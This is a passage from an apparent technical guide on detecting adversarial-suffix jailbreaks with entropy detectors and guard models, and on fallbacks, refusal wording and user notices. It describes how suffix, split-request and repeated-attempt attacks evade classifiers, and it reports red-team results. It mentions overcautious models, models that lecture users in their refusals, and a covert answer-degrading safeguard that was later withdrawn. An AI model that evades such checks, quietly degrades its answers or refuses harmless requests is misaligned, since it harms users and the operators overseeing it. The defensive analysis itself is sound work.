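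Here $s(x)$ is the entropy score, $g(x)$ is the guard's score and $z$ is the estimated log-odds that the prompt is harmful. If the labelled set includes plain requests as well as suffix attacks, the fit will show how much the entropy score adds to the guard, which may be very little.

A guard that normally returns only a label can often provide a score too. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask a guard to grade a prompt from 0 to 9, then average the ten digits, weighted by the probability the guard assigns to each. They do this once for how malicious the prompt is and once for how benign it is, subtract the benign grade from 9, and average the two results. A prompt with a malicious grade of 6 and a benign grade of 7 gets (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. The benign grade is meant to reduce false alarms on prompts that merely sound dangerous.

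Such a score isn't necessarily a calibrated probability, and a threshold that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark.

### Running the guard again without the suspected text

Scores and verdicts will leave some cases unclear, and further checks can help settle them. Because the detectors disagree on about 1,900 of 10,000 prompts, it makes sense to start with the check that takes the least work and use the more demanding ones only on cases that remain in doubt.

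When the entropy detector flags a prompt that the guard labelled safe, the check that takes the least compute is to remove the suspected suffix and run the guard again. If the suffix misled the guard, the guard may now label the remaining request unsafe. If the prompt was a harmless log, removing part of it shouldn't make it look harmful. This check doesn't help with prompts the entropy detector didn't flag, because there is no suspected suffix to remove.

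The idea comes from erase-and-check, a defence described in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Erase-and-check removes different parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If one of those versions is the original harmful request, the filter can check it without the attacker's additions. Testing every version makes it possible to prove a minimum accuracy but takes many filter calls. For example, removing between 1 and 40 tokens from the end takes 40 extra calls.

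The paper also proposes three much faster versions without the guarantee. RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. GreedyEC repeatedly removes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harm score. GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to remove. All three worked against GCG's suffixes, which are mostly gibberish. This is weaker evidence that they work against fluent suffixes, although the reasoning behind the method applies to those too.

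The entropy detector could reduce the search to a few cuts, but its onset estimate may be too early. A cut that removes part of the harmful request could also make the request look harmless. Trying several cuts between the estimated onset and the token where the alarm went off would be safer, but each extra cut is another chance for a false alarm, especially if it leaves half a sentence.

Suppose, hypothetically, that this check flags 70% of the attacks that the guard first missed and 1% of the harmless prompts. Of the 1,758 prompts with an alarm and a safe label, it would flag 37 attacks and 17 harmless prompts. The chance that a prompt is an attack would rise from 3% to 68% in the flagged group and fall below 1% in the remaining group. The operator would have to measure the true rates on fluent suffixes.

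### Asking a second guard

A second guard can check either kind of disagreement, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, a prompt that the first guard labelled unsafe but the entropy detector did not flag might have a 40% chance of being an attack. An unsafe label from a second guard with the same error rates and independent errors would raise that chance to 98%. But if the second guard flagged 90% of the attacks that the first had flagged and 50% of the first guard's false alarms, its unsafe label would raise the chance only to 54%.

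Running the same guard twice on the same text is even less useful. Repeating the call can show that a case is borderline, but it can't correct an error the model makes every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to judge whether answers were harmful, a task much like a guard's. Its label changed in 4.7% of 6,474 cases when they gave it the same text twice.

A different model gives a more independent opinion. A second judge from another developer agreed with the first on 78% to 87% of answers from Vicuna. Much of that agreement could be chance, because Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.59. Both judges rated answers, so guards that judge prompts may agree more or less often. The two guards should apply the same policy, or they may disagree only because their rules differ.

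The first judge refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers, and the second judge labeled 167 of those 240 harmful. An operator should therefore treat a missing verdict as unknown, never as safe.

### Checking the answer

An attack prompt does no harm if the main model refuses to answer it. Wang and colleagues define a successful jailbreak as one that gets past the guard and produces a harmful answer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, even the weakly trained Vicuna gave harmful answers to only 7% of the plain harmful requests and 32% of those with a fixed suffix. When the two detectors disagree about a prompt, checking the main model's answer would often show that it was harmless.

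The answer can also expose an attack that was hard to recognise in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that requests split into harmless-looking pieces often become detectable when the model starts to reassemble them. But a guard that examines only the answer can miss coded language, so it should examine the prompt as well.

Red-teaming results support judging the prompt and answer together. When separate classifiers checked prompts and answers, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours each. When one classifier judged the whole exchange, they found one such jailbreak, after 100 hours. Red-teamers sent the exchange classifier about a third as many queries, so these counts are only rough evidence of an improvement.

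This check takes more compute than checking the prompt again because the main model has to generate at least part of an answer first. The user may also have to wait, unless the system checks the text as it is generated and can stop partway through.

### Asking a person

A person can consider context that a guard ignores, but there aren't enough people to review every disagreement. At two minutes per prompt, reviewing the 143 quiet prompts labelled unsafe in the example would take nearly five hours, and reviewing all 1,900 disagreements would take more than 60. Human review is also usually too slow when a user is waiting for an answer.

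Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one author labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated verdicts, then later relabelled 124 of them and gave the same label 93% of the time. The author found harm in 494 answers and the automated judges found it in 402, but with only one annotator it is hard to tell which labels were right.

The comparison suggests which cases to send to people. The automated judge assessed each answer five times. The annotator agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 80 answers where all five verdicts matched, but where the verdicts were split, the annotator agreed with the majority on only 56% of 341 answers, which was no better than chance. If repeated guard calls give split verdicts, a majority vote is therefore a poor guide to which verdict is right, and a reviewer's time is best spent on those prompts.

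## Choosing what to do with a flagged prompt

An operator has options between answering a suspicious prompt and refusing it. These matter most for prompts that only the entropy detector flags. In the example of 10,000 prompts, refusing all 1,758 of these would stop 53 attacks but also turn away about 1,700 harmless prompts.

### Seven actions, from mildest to strictest

| Action | What a harmless user loses | What it denies an attacker |
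|---|---|---|
| Log the prompt and answer as usual | Some privacy, because the operator keeps the text | Nothing yet, though the record may support later action |
| Answer under closer watch, with a stronger check on the answer | Time, and occasionally a good answer | The harmful answers that the stronger check catches |
| Remove the suspected span and judge the rest again | Part of the question, if the span was the user's own text | The suffix, if the cut is in the right place |
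| Answer with a fallback model | Some quality in the answer | Abilities that only the stronger model has |
| Ask the user to rephrase | A minute or two | This version of the prompt |
| Refuse | The answer | The answer, but the attacker learns that this version failed |
| Review the account | Possibly access to the service for days | Further attempts, unless the attacker opens another account |

A fallback model is a less capable model that answers in place of the one the user chose. It reduces harm only if the harm depends on the model's capability. A weaker model may be unable to find an unknown flaw in a web browser, but it can write a phishing message about as well as a stronger one. The fallback model also needs good safety training of its own. A suffix tuned against the main model may fail on another model, but attackers look for suffixes that work on several, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues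 point out.

Asking the user to rephrase a prompt works poorly after an entropy alarm. A user who pasted in a server log can't reword it, and an attacker's program can quickly generate a new suffix. The request makes more sense when the guard model flags ambiguous wording and the user can narrow the question.

A refusal can still include some help. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, instead of only to answer or refuse. The approach is meant for questions with both good and bad uses, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. If the main model has this training, an operator can let it handle more of the borderline prompts.

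### The expected-cost rule

The operator can compare actions by giving each one two numbers: $c_a$, what action $a$ costs a harmless user, and $q_a$, the share of an attack's harm that it removes. If $p$ is the chance that the prompt is an attack and $M$ is the cost of a missed attack, the expected cost of the action is

$$C_a = (1-p)\,c_a + p\,(1-q_a)\,M$$

The rule is to take the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a missed attack costs 100 and a wrongful refusal costs 1. A fallback answer costs a harmless user 0.2 and removes 80% of the harm of an attack, leaving 20. The three main choices then have these expected costs:

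- allow: $100p$
- fallback: $0.2(1-p) + 20p$
- refuse: $1-p$

Allowing and falling back have the same expected loss when $80p = 0.2(1-p)$, which gives $p$ = 0.25%. Falling back and refusing have the same expected loss when $20p = 0.8(1-p)$, which gives $p$ = 3.8%. The fallback is best between these two values. The next table applies this rule to the four combinations of verdicts, using the chances of an attack from the earlier example.

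| Verdicts | Chance of an attack | Allow | Fallback | Refuse | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, safe | 0.13% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1.00 | Allow |
| Alarm, safe | 3.0% | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.97 | Fallback |
| Quiet, unsafe | 40% | 40 | 8.1 | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Alarm, unsafe | 94% | 94 | 19 | 0.06 | Refuse |

In this example, the operator refuses everything the guard labels unsafe, and the entropy alarm only determines whether a prompt with a safe label goes to the main model or the fallback. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the chances for the four rows are 0.003%, 0.07%, 1.5% and 27%, so the best actions are allow, allow, fallback and refuse. The alarm then changes the action only when the guard has labelled the prompt unsafe, from fallback to refusal.

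These chances again count only suffix attacks. Counting plainly worded harmful requests as well makes refusal the better choice for prompts that only the guard flags, even when suffix attacks are rare. An operator should therefore estimate $p$ from all the harmful prompts the service receives.

The harm from a missed attack, $M$, is an average over all attacks that reach the main model, including those the model refuses by itself. If a successful attack would do 300 units of harm but the model refuses two thirds of the attacks that reach it, $M$ is 100.

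### How the costs move the limits

For any costs, the fallback becomes better than allowing when the odds of an attack, $p/(1-p)$, pass the first value below, and refusal becomes better than the fallback when they pass the second. $R$ is the cost of a wrongful refusal, $F$ is the cost of a fallback answer to a harmless user and $q$ is the share of harm the fallback removes:

$$\frac{F}{qM} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{R-F}{(1-q)M}$$

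| Change to the example | Fallback is best between | Action for "alarm, safe" at 3.0% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% and 3.8% | Fallback |
| A missed attack costs 10 | 2.4% and 29% | Fallback |
| A missed attack costs 1,000 | 0.025% and 0.40% | Refuse |
| The fallback removes only 50% of the harm | 0.40% and 1.6% | Refuse |
| A fallback answer costs a harmless user 0.5 | 0.62% and 2.4% | Refuse |

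When only the entropy detector flags a prompt, the fallback is therefore only narrowly the best choice. The chance of an attack is 3.0%, just under the limit for refusal, and fairly small changes would push it over. Under these assumptions, the expected loss across all 1,758 such prompts is about 5,300 for allowing them, 1,700 for refusing them and 1,400 for using the fallback, so allowing is clearly the worst choice but the other two are close.

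When the loss from a missed attack is set at 1,000, even prompts that neither detector flags have a 0.13% chance of being an attack, which is above the lower limit of 0.025%. The rule then sends nearly all ordinary traffic to the fallback model. That is absurd for a general chat service, but for a narrow subject with catastrophic risks, it may be sensible to withhold the stronger model altogether until better detectors are available.

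A fallback is useful only if the first limit is lower than the second, which requires $F < qR$. The fallback must remove a larger share of the harm than the share of a refusal's cost that it imposes on a harmless user. In the example, it removes 80% of the harm for 20% of the cost. For the grandmother scam, a weaker model might remove only 10% of the harm for the same cost, and the operator should then choose only between allowing and refusing. The limit between allowing and refusing is 1%, so an operator following the rule would refuse every prompt that only the entropy detector flagged. An operator who finds that unacceptable has probably set the cost of a wrongful refusal too low, or needs another check before acting.

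The costs can also depend on the kind of harm. If the guard reports a category, the operator can use a high $M$ for weapons and a lower one for spam. An entropy alarm gives no category, so when the guard labels the same prompt safe, the operator can only use an average cost.

The same formula can compare other actions. Suppose watching the answer more closely causes a delay that counts as a loss of 0.05 for a harmless user, and removes 60% of the harm from an attack. Closer watch is then better than allowing the prompt if the chance of an attack is above 0.08%, and better than the fallback if it is below 0.74%. Prompts that set off neither detector have a 0.13% chance of being attacks, which is within that range, so the operator should check every answer this way, whether or not the prompt was flagged.

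The formula leaves out how unevenly the harm from weak answers is spread among users. A programmer who pastes in logs all day may get the fallback model for most prompts, while someone who asks short questions never does. Twenty weak answers in a row may harm that programmer much more than 20 times 0.2, because they could make the service useless for the job.

### Removing the suspected span

Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that knowing where the suffix is could help a system selectively filter or sanitise the prompt. In the simplest version, the system deletes everything from the suffix's estimated start to the end of the prompt and answers what remains. If this removes the suffix, a well-trained model should refuse the harmful request, as it would have if the suffix had never been added.

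The first difficulty is that cutting at an estimated onset that is too early deletes some of the user's own words. In the nine-token example with no slack, the cut would leave one token of a four-token request. The cut can also change the request's meaning. If someone asks "How do I kill a process that keeps writing lines like these?" and pastes in a log, a cut after the fourth word leaves "How do I kill", which a guard might well label unsafe.

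If the detector places the suffix's onset too late, the first part of the suffix stays in the prompt. Whether that part still works depends on the attack, so the operator would have to measure it.

CPD Online also estimates where the rise began but not where it ended. That suits attacks whose suffix runs to the end of the prompt, but people often paste a document first and ask about it afterwards. If the document sets off the alarm, cutting from the onset to the end also removes the question. If the running sum never returned to zero, the cut removes the entire prompt.

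Even when the system deletes exactly the right text from a flagged prompt, the resulting answer is seldom worth sending. If the remaining request is harmful, the system should refuse it. If it is harmless, the deleted text was most likely a log, some code or a passage to translate, and the user needs an answer that takes it into account. For example, "What does this mean?" can't be answered without the text it refers to. The main exception is a harmless request that includes hostile text the user didn't write, such as text from a copied web page, where deletion would give the user what they wanted. But Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks hidden in retrieved content to future work, so there is no evidence yet that their detector can find such text.

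Removal is more useful for rechecking the prompt with the guard before deciding what to do with the original. With the hypothetical detection rates used earlier, this recheck flags 37 of the 53 attacks and 17 of the 1,705 harmless prompts among those with a detector alarm and a safe label from the guard. Suppose the operator refuses the 54 flagged prompts and sends the rest to the fallback. Counting each wrongful refusal as a loss of 1, the refusals add 17, the 16 remaining attacks add 320 and the 1,688 harmless fallback answers add about 338. The total is 675, less than half the 1,400 for sending every prompt to the fallback. The recheck reduces the loss by about 0.4 per prompt, so it is worth running if the extra guard call and the delay add less than that. The same calculation works with measured detection rates.

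### Before, during or after the answer

Before the answer begins, the operator can take any of the seven actions and can use both detectors. If the guard is slower than the main model, the operator can let the main model start writing but hold back the text. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay the streamed answer in this way for a user who might be violating its policies, while it runs more checks. If the checks fail, the user sees no text.

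Once generation has started, only the guard receives new text to check, but the operator can still use the CPD Online score to set how strictly the guard checks the answer. In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 4.7. If the guard's score is a calibrated log-odds and the two detectors' errors are independent, the operator can lower the guard's cut-off by ln 4.7, or about 1.5, after an alarm. Detectors that track entropy in the answer, such as those of Dang and colleagues or Rubenbauer and colleagues, could add evidence at this stage.

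If the system stops an answer partway through, the operator must decide what to do with the text already written. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two approaches for developers who use the company's API. If the answer is streaming, the text already sent stays in place and the fallback model continues from it. If not, the system drops the partial answer and the fallback model starts again. Continuing spares a harmless user an abrupt break, but an attacker keeps whatever the stronger model wrote before the stop. An operator can limit this by holding back the latest text until the guard has checked it. Without that delay, if the guard runs every 100 tokens, up to 100 tokens of harmful text could reach the user before a check.

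After the model has answered, the operator can't prevent harm from that exchange but can still prevent harm from later ones. No one is waiting for a reply, so a larger model can judge the whole conversation and a person can read the hardest cases. This review matters because attackers can keep trying. In the example, 2.4% of attacks get past both detectors. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have a 70% chance of getting at least one prompt through in 50 attempts.

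*SafeDream* (2026) detects attacks spread over several turns of conversation by combining weak signals over time. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a cumulative sum (CUSUM). It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $A$, and runs a further check when the sum is in a grey zone between a set fraction of $A$ and $A$ itself.

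However, entropy alarms are a poor basis for action against an account. At a false positive rate of 18%, a harmless user who sends 20 prompts has about a 73% chance of triggering at least three alarms. At the guard's rate of 1.1%, the chance of at least three unsafe labels is about 0.1%. These figures assume independent errors, but real errors cluster because people who paste in logs tend to do it repeatedly. An account review should therefore start from the guard's verdicts and use entropy scores as supporting evidence.

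### Anthropic's fallback models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both deployed fallback models, but they use trained classifiers, not entropy, to trigger the switch. Their experience is therefore useful evidence about fallback as an action, but it doesn't show that an entropy alarm is a good reason to fall back. Their classifiers also identify the prompt's subject, which an entropy alarm can't do, and the subject determines which fallback model is used.

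The next table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Fable and Opus are two lines of Claude models.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Development of frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
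| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Opus 5 needs no biology fallback because Anthropic judges it less able than Fable 5 to carry out long research projects that could create serious risks. This fits the cost rule, since a missed attack does less harm when the model is less capable. Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their hidden reasoning outright. Falling back to a weaker model couldn't help much, because the reasoning belongs to the model the user first asked.

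The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. An operator with a similar design should consider how a fallback affects the rest of the conversation, not just a single answer.

In the Claude apps, the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged" is on by default. If a user turns it off, the classifiers still run, but a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model by hand. The API returns a refusal for flagged requests unless the developer has turned on fallback. Developers who do can accept the model Anthropic recommends for the subject or name up to three of their own. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API still returns a refusal, so an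 operator who plans to send a sixth of all traffic to a fallback model would need a lot of spare capacity on it.

Anthropic also uses billing to make repeated attempts more expensive. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained that, at launch, a request was free if a classifier stopped it before any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such refusals in biology, frontier-model development and reasoning extraction, where it measured few false positives. Refusals in cybersecurity remained free. Charging harmless users for wrongful refusals makes those refusals worse, so it makes sense to charge only where the classifiers are more accurate.

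### False positives in biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with almost all biology requests going to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Beneficial and harmful biology can look alike, since making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while researchers improved the classifier.

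In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. After consulting internal and external experts, it rewrote the constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from these rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should see far fewer fallbacks, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

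The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, not just mistaken ones, so it doesn't give the false positive rate before or after the new classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no miss rate. Some false positives are deliberate because the company keeps a safety margin, blocking requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

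Under the cost rule, a very high $M$ puts the limit for fallback so low that the estimated chance of an attack exceeds it for almost any biology question. Anthropic could have raised the limit by accepting more risk. A better classifier instead lowers that estimate for ordinary questions, so they fall below the limit even if it doesn't change.

### OpenAI's rerouting and account checks

In February, OpenAI began rerouting cybersecurity requests made to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. At first the checks applied to accounts, so a flagged user could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex until they verified their identity through a programme for security professionals. OpenAI planned to move most checks to individual requests.

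With GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead held the answer back while a further check ran. The user could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but the system didn't switch unless the user chose to. If an account made repeated risky requests, OpenAI could check all its requests for a time, whatever the subject. By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned the Luna option, only the extra check and the possibility that the product would withhold the answer.

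OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary in the main model, GPT-6 Astra, for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and broader monitoring of their activity. The stricter boundary limits what a suspected attacker can get without changing the answers to unrelated questions. A separate monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. In the API, it stops the task.

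OpenAI's API does not automatically reroute flagged cybersecurity requests. *Cybersecurity checks*, from OpenAI, states that repeated suspicious activity can lead to a temporary loss of access, with an error on each new request. If a developer sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can restrict only the person concerned, after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, including its harmless users. Penalties are harsher in other subjects, such as biology and chemistry, where OpenAI can completely block a user's identifier from its models if it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules. OpenAI says it currently can't reverse such a block.

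## Telling users that a prompt was flagged, and why

An operator who refuses a prompt or sends it to a fallback model also has to decide what to tell the user. The user behind an entropy alarm is usually harmless, but attackers see the same message and can use it to plan their next attempt.

### What the operator can truthfully say

An entropy alarm shows only that part of a prompt is statistically unusual for the model. In the example of 10,000 prompts, a message accusing users of an attack whenever the entropy detector alone raised an alarm would be wrong 97% of the time.

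An unsafe label from the guard supports a stronger statement, because the guard applies a written policy. The operator can name the category and link to the rule, but usually can't say why the guard gave the prompt that label. Even when a guard outputs an explanation, showing the user the rule is safer because the explanation can be unreliable. The message should say only that the prompt "may" break a rule, even when both detectors flag it, since both can be wrong.

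The system needs to tell the user when it refuses, switches models, ignores part of the prompt or stops an answer partway through. It doesn't need to tell the user when the gate only sends the prompt to the guard, because the answer stays the same and the notice would have appeared for more than half of the harmless prompts in the gating test.

### How much to disclose

A notice can contain up to five kinds of information, which help harmless users, developers and attackers to different degrees.

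| What the notice discloses | Harmless user | Developer calling the API | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the system refused or changed the answer | Knows that the service could have given a better answer | Can detect the refusal in code and retry | Learns that this version failed |
| The policy category | Can check the rule and spot a mistake | Can choose a suitable fallback or correct a template | Learns how the guard classified the request |
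| The passage | Can reword or remove it | Can trace it to a file or search result | Learns which text to change |
| What to do next | Can finish the task | Can build the next step into the product | Learns little |
| How to appeal | Can get a mistake corrected | Can report a recurring error | Learns little, but can waste reviewers' time |

The operator should always disclose that the system intervened, because a harmless user may otherwise think a weak answer is the best one available. An attacker can usually recognise a refusal or a weak answer without being told.

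Showing users the exact passage that was flagged is the hardest disclosure to justify. The entropy detector often places the start of the unusual text too early, so the highlighted passage could include the user's own question. Highlighting would also give an attacker precise feedback. A notice that refers to "part of your message" is usually specific enough. If the text came from an attached file, naming the file helps a harmless user and reveals much less than marking the exact words.

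Telling users which detector flagged a prompt helps attackers, because it shows them which one they still have to evade. The operator can limit what attackers learn by giving only a broad category as the reason, never showing scores, and restricting repeated attempts. Harmless users lose little from broad categories and hidden scores, since they couldn't do much with a number such as a CUSUM value of 43.9.

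Limiting the attacker in the earlier example to five attempts instead of 50 lowers the chance of getting a prompt past both detectors from 70% to about 11%. The limit works only if the attacker can't easily open new accounts. Like an account review, the limit should rely on the guard's verdicts rather than entropy alarms.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives users several options after a switch. They can edit the message and retry. Editing matters because the original request stays in the conversation and may trigger another switch. Security professionals and life-science organisations can apply to verification programmes for access with fewer restrictions. Anyone can report a mistaken block through "Send feedback", and Anthropic uses these reports to improve its safeguards. The page doesn't promise a decision on the individual case, so reporting a block is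 not quite an appeal.

A user who has lost an account should be able to appeal to a person who can look at the prompt and reverse the action. The notice can include a reference number that lets the reviewer find the prompt, the scores and the guard's label, without showing them to the user. For a single refused question, a report button is probably enough.

### How users react to refusals

The best evidence on wording comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared five ways of responding to a sensitive question. In the study, 480 people in the United States rated a total of 3,840 responses. Each participant used four chatbots, covering dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy, and saw two questions for each. The researchers gave one question a harmless motive and the other a malicious one. For a question about lighting a fire without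 matches, the harmless motive was a camping trip and the malicious one was destroying evidence.

One question in each pair received a full answer. The other received one of four kinds of refusal:

- A direct refusal declined without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal declined and gave a reason.
- Redirection declined but offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave general information without the specific details, and didn't mention that anything was missing.

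Participants rated each response on scales from 1 to 7. The first row of the table gives the average rating of full answers, and the other rows show how much each kind of refusal changed the rating.

| Response | Helpful | Satisfied | Transparent | Would use again | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
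| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

Refusals that gave a reason scored 1.5 points higher for transparency and about 0.8 points higher for satisfaction than direct refusals. But participants still found explained refusals frustrating, because they didn't get what they had asked for.

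Partial compliance did best on every measure, including transparency, even though it was the only kind of refusal that hid that something was missing. Participants could judge only what they saw, and a vague answer doesn't look like a refusal. This result doesn't justify quietly weakening answers. A more honest version would give the same general information and say that the system had left out some details. Zheng and colleagues didn't test that version, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the useful information and how much from the lack of an explicit refusal.

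The style of the response affected participants' ethical judgments far more than the assigned motive did (η² = 0.219 for style and 0.0004 for motive, on a scale from 0 to 1). An operator therefore has good reason to write refusals carefully even when the guard classifies a request as harmful with high confidence. However, participants were playing a role and reading prepared answers to single questions. They did not lose real work to a false alarm or see a notice that an automated check might be wrong.

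In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how models word refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones on a sample of 100. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% claimed the model was unable to help. Just over half offered help with something else, and 39% immediately provided some safer information. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in 0% to 4% of refusals from those released in early 2026.

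An ethical reason blames the user, who has done nothing wrong if the flag was a false alarm. All the prompts in Li and colleagues' study were harmful, so none of the moral criticism was aimed at a harmless request. Even so, about 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm contained moral criticism, and Li and colleagues worry that it could deepen a distressed user's shame, though they didn't test how users reacted. If the main model writes the notice after an entropy alarm, it may well imitate its usual refusals and lecture someone who only pasted in a log. The operator can avoid this by writing a fixed message.

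In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining why a post had been removed was associated with lower odds of future removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, so the communities that explain removals may differ in other ways. The result is also more relevant to guard labels than to entropy alarms, because users can learn a rule about weapons or privacy from a guard label, whereas an entropy alarm can be triggered by text that breaks no rule, such as a server log.

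### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic tried intervening without telling users, and abandoned the approach within two days. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. When Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answered and the user saw a notice. When a user asked for help with developing frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but the system would make the answer worse without telling the user.

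thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The methods included changing the prompt and applying steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activations. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000.

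AI researchers and policy experts objected to the policy within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and argued that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also feared that academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model properly. The policy affected only a small share of traffic, but nobody could tell whether it had affected a particular weak answer.

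Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, telling reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. From that week, flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, records that the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

Anthropic gave developers a practical reason for hiding the safeguard, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives. The concern seems to have been genuine, because when Anthropic changed the policy, it warned that users might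 see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

But a visible false positive is easier to notice and correct. The day after the release, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model. By the time the writer's article appeared, the same question received a normal answer. If Fable 5 had given a vague reply instead, the writer might have blamed the model and never suspected a classifier.

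The suspicion also outlasted the safeguard. In November, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Anthropic was again denying such claims. The company repeated that it had removed the hidden safeguard in June and attributed some of the recent reports to an overcautious model.

A silent fallback after an entropy alarm would affect far more people than Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect. In the example, 17.6% of prompts set off the entropy alarm but received a safe label from the guard. That is nearly 600 times the share Anthropic expected for its safeguard. The same objection applies to silently deleting a suspected suffix and answering the rest of the prompt.

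### Refusal reasons and billing in an API

Developers need a reason that their software can read. Anthropic returns a refusal as a normal response with "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. The response usually includes a category and a short explanation. Developers should show users the explanation but base their code on the category, because the explanation's wording can change.

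The five categories are cybersecurity, biology, frontier-model development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other harms. They are broad enough to reveal little about the classifier, but they can help a developer fix a mistake. For example, a harmless application may trigger a refusal for reasoning extraction by asking the model to fill in a field called "reasoning" before it answers. A developer who sees that category can remove the field instead of guessing which part of the prompt to change, which might take hours.

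If a refusal matches no named category, the API returns null for both the category and the explanation. An operator could do the same after an entropy alarm, since the detector can't identify a policy category. The operator should also return null for some of the guard's less common categories, so that a null doesn't reveal that the entropy detector flagged the prompt. Null values make refusals harder for honest developers to diagnose, so support staff should be able to look up the cause from the request's ID.

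When a fallback model answers, the response from Anthropic's API names that model and marks the point where it took over. For about an hour afterward, the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model to avoid another likely refusal. These turns have no marker, because no model has refused them. A developer who wants to keep users informed therefore has to check which model wrote each answer.

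Anthropic says it charges for some refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A charge for a few hundred input tokens won't deter someone with a single question, but it adds up for a program that tries thousands of variants. Refusals with a null category that come before any output are free, but they still count towards the account's rate limits.

Charging for refusals based only on an entropy alarm would be unfair, because harmless users would pay nearly all the charges. Anthropic's free refusals with a null category are a better example to follow here. The rate limits still slow down an attacker without billing a harmless user for pasting in a log.

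### What EU law requires

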